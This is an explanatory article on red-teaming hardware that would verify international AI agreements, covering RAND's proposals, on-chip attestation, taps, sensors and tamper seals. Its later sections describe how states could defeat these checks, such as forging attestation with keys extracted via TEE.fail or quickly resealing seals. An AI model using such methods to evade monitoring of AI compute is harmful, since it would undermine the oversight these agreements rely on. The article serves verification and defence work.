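# Stress-Testing and Red-Teaming Hardware That Would Verify AI Agreements

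## What did RAND find untested?

Developers train and run the most capable AI systems on AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of machine learning. A single system may use thousands of these chips for months. The chips are costly, only a few factories make the advanced ones, and the data centres that house them draw a great deal of power, so proposals for international agreements on AI mostly try to govern the chips. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they can't learn from counting what the chips compute, which is usually what an agreement to limit or test AI systems is about. Several proposals therefore rely on further hardware: security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and enclosures that show signs of tampering.

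The party with the strongest motive to defeat this hardware may be a government that owns the building where it is installed and everything inside. Stress-testing is meant to find out whether the hardware would hold. It includes red teaming, in which skilled people try to defeat a system as a real adversary would, and trials of reliability, false alarms and use under real conditions. In November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). His proposed compact would include independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026).

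In July 2025 RAND, a US research organisation, released *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how states could check one another's compliance. The paper describes more than 20 verification methods and concludes that states could eventually combine them into a system with a good deal of redundancy. It adds that "many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested".

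RAND's researchers reviewed the literature and held 18 interviews with experts in computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations. They red-teamed each method on paper by looking for ways a major government might cheat it, amending the design and trying again, until the next step would have needed its own research project. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, which is encouraging about the designs but is little evidence of how any device would behave in an adversary's possession.

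The paper covers only large-scale computing, which it defines as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over multiple months. A much lower threshold could cover hardware in people's homes, since 100 high-end gaming processors have roughly the computing power of 33 H100s, a data-centre chip from the US designer NVIDIA. With the higher threshold, a small violation may go undetected.

### Four checks on one rule

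Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security. The Prover is the party whose AI chips are under scrutiny, here usually a state or a company acting with it. The Verifier, which may be another state or an international body, checks the Prover's compliance. The Prover declares its large data centres and how it uses them. The Verifier then has to establish that the declared uses comply with the rules and that the declaration omits no large uses.

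Suppose an agreement requires every frontier model to pass a test before wide release, and the test measures how much the model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. The Prover trains a model and declares its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), training data, code and later use. The Verifier must first check whether this declaration is true, because the Prover could hand over a weaker model than the one it offers to users, and the test result would then not apply to the model people use. Once the Verifier knows it has the right model, it runs the test and learns the result, ideally without seeing the weights.

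That deals with declared use. But the same data centre may also have trained a more dangerous model that nobody submitted for testing, so the Verifier has to account for nearly all the computing done there. The Prover may also own another data centre it never declared.

A Prover who intends to cheat will target the weakest of these checks. If three of them would each catch a violation 95 percent of the time and the fourth only 30 percent, the whole system would catch that Prover about 30 percent of the time. The calculation is more complicated if the Prover spreads small violations over several checks, as the authors acknowledge. A strong result for one device is therefore little evidence that an agreement as a whole can be verified.

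To avoid relying on one method, Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks. Three use hardware: on-chip security features, network taps and analog sensors. The other three use people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

### What each hardware layer would observe

On-chip verification relies on security features built into the AI chip. The essential one is secure boot, which should ensure that a chip starts only with approved system software. If the Verifier has approved that software, the software can log what the chip does. Confidential Computing, a set of hardware features that run a program in isolation, would also help. Even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter the isolated program, and a Verifier could test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets.

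A chip with these features can produce an attestation, a signed statement about what hardware and software it is running. Baker and colleagues want to extend the idea to whole workloads, so that a certificate would confirm that a model came from specific code and data. The Verifier could then trace the history of the model in the weapons test. A Prover might delete a certificate it wanted to hide. To detect this, either the chip would keep a protected count of the certificates it had issued, or the Verifier would check that the certificates account for all the hours the chips had run.

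Much of this exists in commercial form. Companies including NVIDIA and Huawei have implemented or announced Confidential Computing for AI chips, and the UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot of confidential safety tests. Nobody has a reliable way to recognise model weights and data that the Prover has deliberately disguised. The authors also doubt that current versions of the security features would resist attack. The features need designs that outside experts have vetted, and chip makers would have to adopt them.

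Off-chip verification monitors an unmodified AI chip with separate devices. Network taps copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips or between servers, including the small programs that the chips execute. The Verifier re-runs some of these programs on trusted machines to confirm that they do what they appear to do. It would then infer from the whole sample that the cluster had run only the declared workload, but Baker and colleagues call this inference an unsolved problem. The taps are also a problem because the most informative ones would sit between individual chips, where manufacturers would have to redesign proprietary connections. The best-known proposal of this kind is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), which puts a rule-checking processor and an AI chip inside a secure enclosure.

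Taps and Confidential Computing are supposed to back each other up, but they may partly interfere with each other, because encryption hides the traffic that a tap needs to read. The Prover would have to share keys with machines under its own supervision or leave Confidential Computing off in normal operation.

Analog sensors record physical quantities such as power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. The Verifier uses them for a kind of bookkeeping: it estimates how much computing the chips did and compares the total with what the declared work should have needed. In the simplest version, meters count the hours for which chips were active, and the Verifier calculates

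chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that useful work achieves. Some invented round numbers show where the trouble lies. Let 10,000 chips run for 100 days, which makes 24 million chip-hours, and let each chip have a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The Prover declares a training run of 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At 50 percent utilisation that run needs 20 million chip-hours, and four million are missing. At about 42 percent it needs all 24 million, and nothing is missing.

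A Verifier who assumed 50 percent utilisation would mistake an honest Prover with slightly inefficient software for a cheat. If the Verifier assumed 42 percent and the Prover secretly managed 50, the Prover would gain the equivalent of some 1,700 chips for the whole period, close to the scale that the paper sets out to detect. Real utilisation runs from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. The paper lists several missing parts, including better models of the utilisation each workload can achieve and the power pattern it should leave.

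Sensors can measure the amount of computing but not its purpose. The Verifier would therefore also re-run random portions of the declared training on a trusted cluster, a small set of machines that both sides have secured, and check whether the results match. A Prover could try to write code or choose data so that a false record reproduces correctly. Researchers have proposed tests for this, supported by limited experiments, and Baker and colleagues think new forms of the trick are quite possible.

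### Why people are ready sooner

RAND's researchers expect that the on-chip and off-chip layers "will likely be circumventable until there is substantial progress" on these problems. This is partly because the adversary in an agreement between rival states would be a government, which could direct the chip designer, the factory and the cloud provider all at once. Commercial security normally lets a customer trust at least one of them. Several of the security experts interviewed said this was very different from the situations they usually plan for.

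The on-chip layer has another disadvantage because the same chip runs the computation and verifies it. Extra security can slow the chip or delay its release, and buyers pay for speed. Flaws in the silicon are also usually permanent. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Off-chip devices avoid the worst of these problems because engineers can design them for security alone and fit some of them to existing chips, but inferring a chip's activity from outside can introduce errors.

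Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need no new technology, and states have used all of them before. They rely on it being hard to keep many people quiet. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model listed 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini listed 1,254, without counting the staff who built or maintained the data centres. Tampering with chips would also need accomplices, so these methods offer some protection to the hardware too, though how much is unclear. A state could confine a violation to a few loyal and closely watched people, and RAND notes that automating AI research may reduce the number it needs.

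### The list of problems and the order of work

Baker and colleagues name eleven open problems for the hardware layers. They chose problems that are hard, neglected given their difficulty, and important to verification, and they left out technology that would be easy to abuse, such as lie detection. The table sorts their list into methods to devise and equipment to build or adopt.

| Layer | Methods to devise | Equipment to build or adopt |
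|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Identify code, models and data despite disguise; check that a scanned chip matches its stated design | Vetted, open-source designs for secure boot, Confidential Computing and tamper-proofing; adoption in leading AI chips |
| Network taps | Show from intercepted data that a cluster ran only the declared workload | Suitable taps; small trusted clusters |
| Analog sensors | Detect code and data made to fool re-running; predict a workload's best utilisation and power pattern | Suitable sensors; tamper-proof server enclosures |

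Five of the eleven problems are questions of method that better hardware would not settle. For example, a perfectly sealed network tap is of little use to a Verifier who cannot interpret what it records. As of early 2025, most of the problems were receiving little or no work.

The paper proposes initial development and pilot programmes, followed by world-class red teaming, and only then manufacturing and deployment. It suggests that intelligence agencies could do the red teaming, or that it could be an international competition under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The paper recommends this order because the organisations that can do the later steps have limited time and should not spend it on immature designs. One hardware security academic interviewed for the paper said that the United States has perhaps a handful of groups that are very good at offensive hardware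 research, and 100 to 200 researchers in the field, including graduate students. The $120 billion replacement bill is another reason to attack a design before anyone makes millions of copies.

Researchers can try some attacks without waiting for pilots, however. For instance, they can already use ordinary machines to explore whether a false training record can go undetected when the training is re-run.

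### Readiness in 2026

The RAND finding largely holds in later assessments. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, or speculative. Physical inspection was rated currently deployable, and attestation with existing commercial features was rated near-term. Attestation that could resist a state with physical access to the chips was rated "requires R&D", which means technically plausible but without working prototypes. Cryptographic proof of training and FlexHEG received the same rating. The mechanisms that a treaty would most need were also the least mature. For on-chip counters that measure computing, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, or five and a half to eight years in total.

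Ansari rates power monitoring as deployable now for coarse detection, such as noticing that a building runs a large cluster, but the RAND scheme needs sensors precise enough for bookkeeping. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection of AI training raises false alarms. Software that uses power and network data to distinguish training from other work has reached 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to mislead it.

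These grades summarise published literature, and Ansari attacked no devices. For *Beyond Training* (2026), a companion paper on governing AI systems in use, an outside technical expert also independently rated seven of the paper's 20 mechanisms. This check can show whether two readers grade a description alike, but not whether the hardware would survive an attack.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, makes much the same distinction between checks by people and checks by hardware. According to MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by its staff, inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately, but remote checks by the chips themselves need better tamper-proofing, and existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

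Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more optimistic about declared data centres. They compared eight proposals for agreements, including RAND's, and expect that inspectors, cameras, on-chip features and off-chip devices together could prevent violations there. Their confidence depends heavily on the fallback of cutting the power if monitoring leaves doubt. They call it an open question whether off-chip methods can cover every chip that lacks its own security.

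RAND worries more about undeclared data centres. Satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The paper defines large-scale use as starting at thousands of chips, so a hidden site could meet that definition, escape satellite detection, and have no tap or sensor attached.

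## How can hardware be tested against a state that owns it?

Product testers usually assume that the owner of a device wants it to be secure. A bank, for example, guards its payment terminals and reports faults because it loses money when a thief breaks into one. A Prover has the opposite interest. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing today's security components again for this use, because verification devices would attract more determined attacks and a successful attack could do more harm.

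A state can also start its attack before anyone installs the hardware. If it helps design the device that will monitor it, it could introduce a subtle weakness, and Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think such weaknesses may be very hard to rule out. A state that controls the supply chain would have the design files and as many practice samples as it wanted. It would also have the money. RAND puts the price of four million H100s at $120 billion, so a state with that many could spend $3 billion on defeating the checks and add less than 3 percent to its costs.

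### Covert and overt adversaries

A covert adversary will spend heavily on cheating but has to avoid detection, while an overt adversary breaks the agreement without trying to hide it.

Tamper-evident hardware may be enough to deter a covert adversary, because an inspector who finds signs of tampering can expose the violation and the other side can respond. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state could assign hundreds of specialists to a covert operation, but inspections and foreign intelligence would still limit what they could do. None of this helps once a state has expelled the inspectors. If the agreement must restrict the chips even then, the hardware has to be tamper-responsive.

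The right response to tampering depends on what the hardware protects. If it protects a secret, it can erase its keys and stop sending its regular "all OK" signal, which prompts the Verifier to investigate. If it has to prevent future use of the chip, it must disable the chip permanently before the attacker can remove the guard, which makes false alarms expensive. If 10,000 devices each had a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm per day, the owner would lose about one chip a day, or $11 million worth of H100s a year.

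The number of devices an attacker must compromise also depends on the goal. Petrie and Aarne note that one may be enough to steal sensitive data, while escaping a limit on chip use may require altering thousands or millions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that someone who steals a chip's private key could falsely report the chip's location.

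Ansari argues that even a state with specialist semiconductor laboratories could not economically edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. Ansari considers a backdoor added during design, manufacture or packaging the more serious threat, because it would spread through a whole production run. Petrie and Aarne are less confident that attacks on individual chips would be uneconomic. They think a state acting openly might use thousands of experts to turn a weakness into a routine procedure for attacking chips. Whether this would be worthwhile depends largely on the cost per device, which they find difficult to estimate. If altering a chip cost $5,000, an invented figure, altering 10,000 chips would cost $50 million, a sixth of what the state paid for them. At $500,000 per chip, the state would do better to buy new ones in secret.

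### What inspections and failed attacks can show

A covert state that alters many chips has to get them past inspectors. Suppose the inspectors pick devices at random from a large fleet. Their chance of exposing at least one altered device is

P = 1 − (1 − fd)<sup>n</sup>

where f is the share of devices altered, d is the chance that inspecting an altered device reveals the alteration, and n is the number of devices inspected. Each inspection exposes the cheating with probability fd, and the state escapes only if all n inspections miss.

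If a state alters 1 percent of its devices and inspectors examine a sample of 300, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered device, provided they recognise every altered device they examine. That chance falls to 78 percent if they recognise half of them and 26 percent if they recognise one in ten. At one in ten, they would need to inspect about 3,000 devices to reach 95 percent. Larger violations are easier to catch. If the state altered 10 percent of its devices, 300 inspections would give a 95 percent chance even if inspectors recognised only one in ten. But sampling offers little protection against the theft of a single key, because a sample of 300 from a fleet of 10,000 would include the one affected device only 3 percent of the time.

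The formula also assumes that inspections succeed or fail independently, which may overstate the chance of detection. A state would probably use the same method on all its chips, and inspectors who miss it once are likely to keep missing it. If d = 0.1 is the chance that the inspectors know the method at all, P can't exceed 10 percent however many chips they examine. The Prover must also be unable to influence the sample, and Petrie and Aarne mention that a cheating Prover could report altered devices as lost.

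A Verifier would estimate d by red teaming. The team alters some devices and mixes them with untouched ones, and inspectors who don't know which are which try to pick out the altered ones. The team can also record how often its attempts to defeat a device succeed. Even if 30 comparable, independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, because (1 − 0.095)<sup>30</sup> is about 5 percent. It would take 299 failed attempts in a row to bring that limit below 1 percent. These figures are again illustrations, and such a limit applies only to the methods and skill that the team tried.

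In *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston (2005) argues that every security device has many vulnerabilities, so an assessment that finds none is worthless and should be redone. Johnston worked on the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, a US national laboratory. The rule is sensible for an open-ended search, but it seems too strong for a narrow trial such as sorting altered devices from untouched ones, where a perfect score is informative.

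### What certificates cover

Buyers of secure hardware often rely on certificates. FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the devices that hold keys and encrypt data. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) sets out the current version, which covers eleven areas, including physical security, self-tests and the management of secrets. According to atsec (2019), a testing laboratory, a level 2 module must show evidence of tampering, a level 3 module must detect and respond when covers or doors are opened, and a level 4 module needs an envelope that detects tampering. AMD's *Physical Security* adds that the response should erase unprotected secrets immediately, and that level 4 modules should resist faults induced by an attacker.

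These requirements suit a device meant mainly to keep a secret, but erasing the keys may not stop an owner who only wants the chip's computing power. A level 4 certificate also doesn't establish how much a state would have to spend on an attack, or that thousands of installed devices match the one the laboratory examined. O'Gara and colleagues suggest similar standards for AI hardware, with additions for high-performance chips and for side channels, which are unintended signals, such as power use, that reveal what a device is doing. Much of the existing research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas AI chips draw hundreds of watts.

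As of April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly reported breaking any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. The makers disclose little about the devices' defences, and it is unclear how well they would withstand attacks by a state.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, comes closer to measuring an attacker's effort. For smart cards and similar devices, evaluators score an attack on factors such as time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product, according to *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They score finding the attack and carrying it out separately, then add the results (Joint Interpretation Library, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices*,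 2024). A product counts as resistant to attackers of "High" potential if attacks on it score 31 points or more, according to the industry standards body GlobalPlatform (2026).

That top band has no upper limit, so the grade doesn't distinguish a product that a good laboratory could eventually break from one that would need a national programme. The total also combines the effort of finding an attack, which a state does once, with the effort of carrying it out, which a state must repeat on every chip in a large fleet. Standard tests can also guide the attacker. Eurosmart (2019), an industry association, warns that attackers will find out which tests an automated checklist includes and focus on what it leaves out.

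Certified devices have had serious flaws that evaluators missed. EUCLEAK, a side-channel attack, allowed someone with physical access to clone certain YubiKey security keys. Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks* reported that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through some 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level, and that the attack needed equipment worth €11,000. Owners could not repair the affected keys. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that some other products certified by Germany's cybersecurity agency needed updated software and new certificates. *sec-certs*, a study of certification records, linked an attack on the chip in Google's Titan security key to seven Common Criteria certificates. Baker and colleagues also cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020.

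These cases show that a highly certified product can remain vulnerable for years to an attack that a small firm could afford. They don't provide a failure rate, because researchers seldom publish failed attempts to break a device.

### The Los Alamos seal tests

Tamper-evident seals have something closer to a failure rate. A seal is meant to show an inspector that someone got in, not to keep anyone out. The Los Alamos team counted a seal as defeated if they could open and reseal it, or replace it with a counterfeit, without inspectors noticing during their usual inspection.

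*New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports successful attacks on all 244 seal designs studied in detail. The fastest attack on each design took one practised person with low-tech tools an average of 1.4 minutes, with a median of 43 seconds. The median time to devise an attack was 12 minutes. Expensive electronic seals were little better than cheap mechanical ones, and about 19 percent of the designs played a role in nuclear safeguards, according to Security Laboratories (2020).

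The evidence that inspectors would have missed the attacks is less complete. The team developed 393 attacks, proved 7 percent of them in rigorous blind tests with the seals' actual users or inspectors, and tested another 7 percent informally. For 52 percent it relied on users who had seen a demonstration or heard a briefing, and for the other 34 percent on its own judgement. The seals are also at least 20 years old, so the results are better evidence of the value of testing than of how any particular modern device would perform.

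Petrie and Aarne accept that attackers can break some older seals but doubt that anyone could tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's chips unnoticed. The seals alone would not be much of an obstacle, since one person taking 43 seconds per seal could open and reseal 10,000 of them in about 120 hours. Protection would have to come from cameras, guards and the longer time needed to alter the chips behind the seals. A realistic red-team exercise would therefore include the whole building.

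Johnston found simple, inexpensive countermeasures for 60 percent of the attacks, mostly changes to how people install and inspect the seals. However, *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reports that users almost never made such changes. The team also built prototype seals that store a piece of information at installation and erase it when someone opens them. An attacker can hide the evidence of tampering on an ordinary seal, but would have to recreate the erased information to hide the opening of a prototype. Tamper-responsive enclosures that erase a key use the same idea.

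### Checking a chip against its design

Seals can't reveal a change that the factory built into the chip. To look for one, inspectors would take a random sample of chips, remove their layers one at a time and scan each layer with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues describe checking whether the scanned layout matches the designer's declared layout, and whether that layout corresponds to the declared circuit. The semiconductor industry already uses these methods in fault investigations and patent disputes.

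Inspecting a chip layer by layer destroys it, and an advanced chip can have up to 100 layers. Inspectors could save time by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, but 100 layers would use up $3 million worth of H100s, not counting the cost of microscopes and staff. They could scan only the part of the chip that handles security, but would then have to confirm that the rest of the chip depends on it, because a correct security module could be a decoy. O'Gara and colleagues add that the equipment is becoming cheaper for attackers too.

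Even a perfect match only shows that the factory built the declared design, which may itself contain a flaw or a backdoor. Formal verification partly addresses this problem by producing a computer-checkable mathematical proof that a design has a stated property, such as never releasing a key. Security software on NVIDIA's chips appears to have such proofs, according to Petrie and Aarne. The method is laborious and works best on small, simple designs, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest reserving it for the most critical components.

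Baker and colleagues expected in 2025 that AI would make formal verification cheaper, but they reported no measured saving on a chip design. AI provers can do much of the work of writing a proof, but people still have to agree on what the proof should show. A proof about a circuit's logic also doesn't cover an attacker who physically disturbs the chip. Verifying the same security module with and without AI provers would directly measure the saving.

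### Should the designs be public?

Johnston argues that secrecy fails in the long run and that defenders should assume the adversary understands their hardware. Openness also helps in an agreement between rivals, because the Prover will want to confirm that a monitoring device in its data centre is not also a spying device. Baker and colleagues recognise these benefits but worry that published details would help a Prover deceive the device, especially if engineers have had little time to fix its weaknesses. The Titan case lends this worry some support, because public certification reports helped the researchers identify related products that they could study more easily (*sec-certs*, 2023).

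Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details and keeping others confidential. The hardware itself is hard to keep secret because the Prover has it and can take samples apart, and any hardware secret is lost for good once someone discovers it. It makes more sense to hide which devices the inspectors will choose and which additional tests they will run, since those choices can change after every inspection.

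### Who should do the testing?

Companies know their own products best, but they have commercial reasons not to search too hard for flaws. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024, although it has also worked with outside reviewers. Companies that pay outsiders to report flaws rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical ones.

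RAND's suggested contest under NIST, the US standards institute, would bring in independent teams, and both sides could examine the results. But a rival state might distrust an American organiser, and the entrants might lack the equipment or patience of a government programme. Intelligence agencies, which RAND also suggested, are the closest match to the real adversary. However, they have a motive to keep quiet about any flaw they find, since a flaw in a shared device could help an agency spy on the other side or help its own government cheat.

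Each agency would want to fix any flaw that its rival might exploit, but it might also want to keep the flaw for its own use, and outsiders can't tell which motive it acted on. An agency's report of a flaw is therefore good evidence that the flaw exists, but a report that it found nothing is only weak evidence that the device is secure. Organisers could plant flaws in the test devices to check whether a team finds and reports them. An agency that couldn't tell planted flaws from accidental ones would risk exposure by withholding any. A public contest followed by separate tests by both sides' agencies looks better than either the contest or the agency tests alone.

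Whoever does the work needs the budget to finish it. Johnston's team followed a twelve-step process whose last four steps were perfecting attacks, demonstrating them, rigorously testing them, and then testing the countermeasures. Sponsors rarely paid for these steps, partly because the results made security managers uncomfortable.

### How much security is enough?

Petrie and Aarne argue that the hardware does not need to withstand every attack, as long as cheating is not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. Ansari similarly proposes that, against states, the standard should be that tampering is detectable, as in international nuclear inspections, rather than impossible.

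A simple calculation shows what this requires. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if it is caught. Ignoring the cost of the attack, cheating doesn't pay when

G ÷ L < P ÷ (1 − P)

With the earlier inspection figures, a 95 percent chance of detection deters a state unless its gain from evasion is more than about 19 times its loss if caught. At a 78 percent chance, the limit falls to 3.5 times the loss, and at 26 percent to about a third of the loss. O'Gara and colleagues think evasion could bring a considerable economic or military advantage, so a state might well value the gain above the loss. Imperfect hardware can still deter such a state, but only if inspectors recognise a good share of altered devices.

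The Prover will also act on its own estimate of P. A state that has found a method the inspectors don't know will estimate its risk of detection as near zero, whatever the Verifier's tests found. The remaining risk would come from other sources, such as whistleblowers.

The calculation doesn't apply to an overt adversary, which has already accepted the consequences of being caught. Such an adversary will compare the value of the chips with the cost of freeing them from their restrictions, including the chips it destroys in failed attempts. That cost could be high for the first few chips and then fall quickly as the attackers improve. A red team should therefore continue after its first success, until the cost per chip stops falling.

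## How well have the security features in existing chips withstood attack?

Nobody has yet run tests like these on a finished verification system. But researchers have attacked the commercial security features that an on-chip system would build on, including some in the servers that house NVIDIA's AI chips.

### How a chip proves what it is running

In on-chip verification, the Verifier never sees the computation itself and has to rely on a signed report from the chip. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how this usually works. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret key. As the machine starts, the hardware takes a short digital fingerprint of the software it loads. It puts the fingerprint in a report and signs the report with an attestation key, which the secret key certifies as belonging to that chip. The Verifier checks the signature,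 then follows a chain of certificates back to the manufacturer to confirm that the signing key belongs to a chip the manufacturer made.

An AI server needs two such chains because an ordinary processor (CPU) directs the AI chips. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote party checks reports from both the CPU and the NVIDIA chip, and the NVIDIA chip releases its session keys only after the checks succeed.

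All this depends on nobody else having the key. Theft of an attestation key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees", according to *πCreds* (2026). A Prover who extracts the key can write a report that lists approved software, sign it, and run something else. Checking the signature would not expose the lie, because the signature would be genuine. In the weapons test, the Prover could certify that its users receive the model the Verifier tested, and serve them another.

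### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on Confidential Computing in server CPUs. All three require the attacker to physically attach a device to the machine. WireTap and Battering RAM affected Intel's third-generation Xeon processors, which use an older type of memory, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). The third attack, TEE.fail, is named after the "trusted execution environment", the isolated area in which a protected program runs. It works with newer memory, and Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, also defeated the protection on AMD's Zen 5 server processors.

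Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines using equipment they built for under $1,000 from parts that hobbyists can buy second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Intel's own system rated the machines as fully up to date, so a Verifier who insisted on the latest updates would not have detected the attack.

The researchers could use forged CPU reports to pass off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. In two applications, they passed NVIDIA's check while running unprotected workloads. NVIDIA's scheme uses the protected part of the CPU as its trust anchor, so they did not have to break the NVIDIA chip, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

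A Verifier could reduce the value of a single stolen key by keeping a list of every declared CPU. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that the manufacturer's certificates tie an attestation key to the identity number of the CPU it came from. A thousand servers reporting under one number would therefore stand out. The Prover would then have to repeat the attack on each server, which might still be cheap. For 10,000 H100s in servers of eight, even buying a new $1,000 kit for each of the 1,250 servers would cost only $1.25 million, compared with $300 million for the chips. Labour and the risk of discovery would probably matter more than the cost of equipment.

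### Why vendors exclude physical attacks

In response to TEE.fail, Intel maintained that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, meaning its products are not designed to stop them. AMD took the same position. Neither company planned to issue mitigations, according to SC Media. Intel told the researchers that it could not fix current CPUs with an update.

Leaving out physical attacks is reasonable for a cloud customer, who mainly wants protection from other customers and from intruders who reach the system through software. The cloud company guards the building, and it would lose business if it were caught attacking its own clients. Leaving out physical attacks also makes the chips more useful. Makers of server CPUs chose low overhead over physical resistance, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey. Intel's earlier design for personal computers resisted physical attacks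 but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, far too little for a large language model. The server version was meant to protect a terabyte.

However, Wombatech (2025) reports that chipmakers don't state this exclusion prominently and that they promote these features for servers at remote sites, where physical access is a leading threat.

Under a treaty, the company or state guarding the building is the suspected attacker, so the attacks that vendors exclude are among those the Verifier should most expect. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a neutral third party, such as a cloud provider, hold any machine that one side has a reason to attack. Rival states are unlikely to hand their largest data centres to a neutral company, but they might let one hold the small trusted cluster on which a Verifier re-runs declared work.

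Since the manufacturers can't patch the CPUs, some of the newer responses try to establish who holds them. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign a certificate confirming that it owns a particular CPU. Sakurai built a similar tool that covers Intel, AMD and Arm designs and adds only about five milliseconds to an Intel check. Either would help if a body that both sides trust held the machines and signed the certificates, but a certificate signed by the Prover would confirm only that the Prover, the suspected attacker, has the machine.

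### New results on NVIDIA chips

TEE.fail bypassed the NVIDIA chip itself. The chip's Confidential Computing system is proprietary, complex and hard for outsiders to inspect, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) had to reconstruct how it works before they could assess its security in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that attestation on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell servers does not yet cover the software that manages the links between AI chips, or the tables that route traffic across them. A customer can check the CPU and whether each chip is in its protected mode. Large training runs depend on the links between chips, so a Verifier would want evidence about them too.

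*PAGE404* (2026) describes attacks on the isolation between users who share one NVIDIA Grace Hopper chip. Such attacks could matter if the Verifier's confidential tests ran beside the Prover's own programs. The paper's reviewers thought it was the first security analysis of that chip and of its method for separating users. They would have liked stronger attacks, such as recovering a language model's inputs or outputs.

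Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) covers two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, on NVIDIA's consumer and workstation cards. GeForge gave the attacker full control of the host computer. That is serious in a shared system, but a Prover already has full control of its own computers.

None of these researchers reported extracting a signing key from an NVIDIA data-centre chip. NVIDIA may have protected the key well, or few people may have tried. If *PAGE404* really was the first security analysis of Grace Hopper, the lack of attempts is at least part of the explanation.

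### RAND's doubts

Baker and colleagues published their doubts about current and next-generation AI chips a few months before TEE.fail. They applied the same analysis to the CPUs in the same cluster, which TEE.fail successfully attacked.

One assessment called the record of hardware security "mixed at best". Individual researchers with little money had defeated the protections of leading companies, and Apple, SpaceX and NVIDIA had all suffered secure boot failures. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and related technologies. That count is harder to interpret, because companies that search more thoroughly also find more flaws.

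Commercial incentives make these features hard to improve. One hardware security expert told RAND that it is "very difficult" to convince chip companies to give up performance for security, and the companies seldom invite leading outside laboratories to attack their designs. Verifiers also have to worry about who supplied the chip, which ordinary customers can mostly ignore. An American Verifier would have little reason to trust a chip from Huawei, and a Chinese Verifier would have similar doubts about NVIDIA.

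Updates can repair some firmware, but not a chip's circuits or the code in its read-only memory. RAND puts the cost of replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips that NVIDIA shipped in 2023 alone, at $120 billion. Fixing TEE.fail should cost less, since the flaw is in the CPU, not the more expensive AI chip. But Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for robust hardware fixes.

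One of RAND's criticisms is now partly out of date. Baker and colleagues noted that NVIDIA had no bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. In July 2025 the security company Intigriti announced private bounty programmes for NVIDIA and an unpaid programme for reporting flaws in any of its products, according to Barlow (2025), in *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program*. NVIDIA now also has a public bounty of up to $15,000, half the price of an H100 in RAND's illustration. (On its own page for reporting vulnerabilities, NVIDIA still says that it has no bounty programme.)

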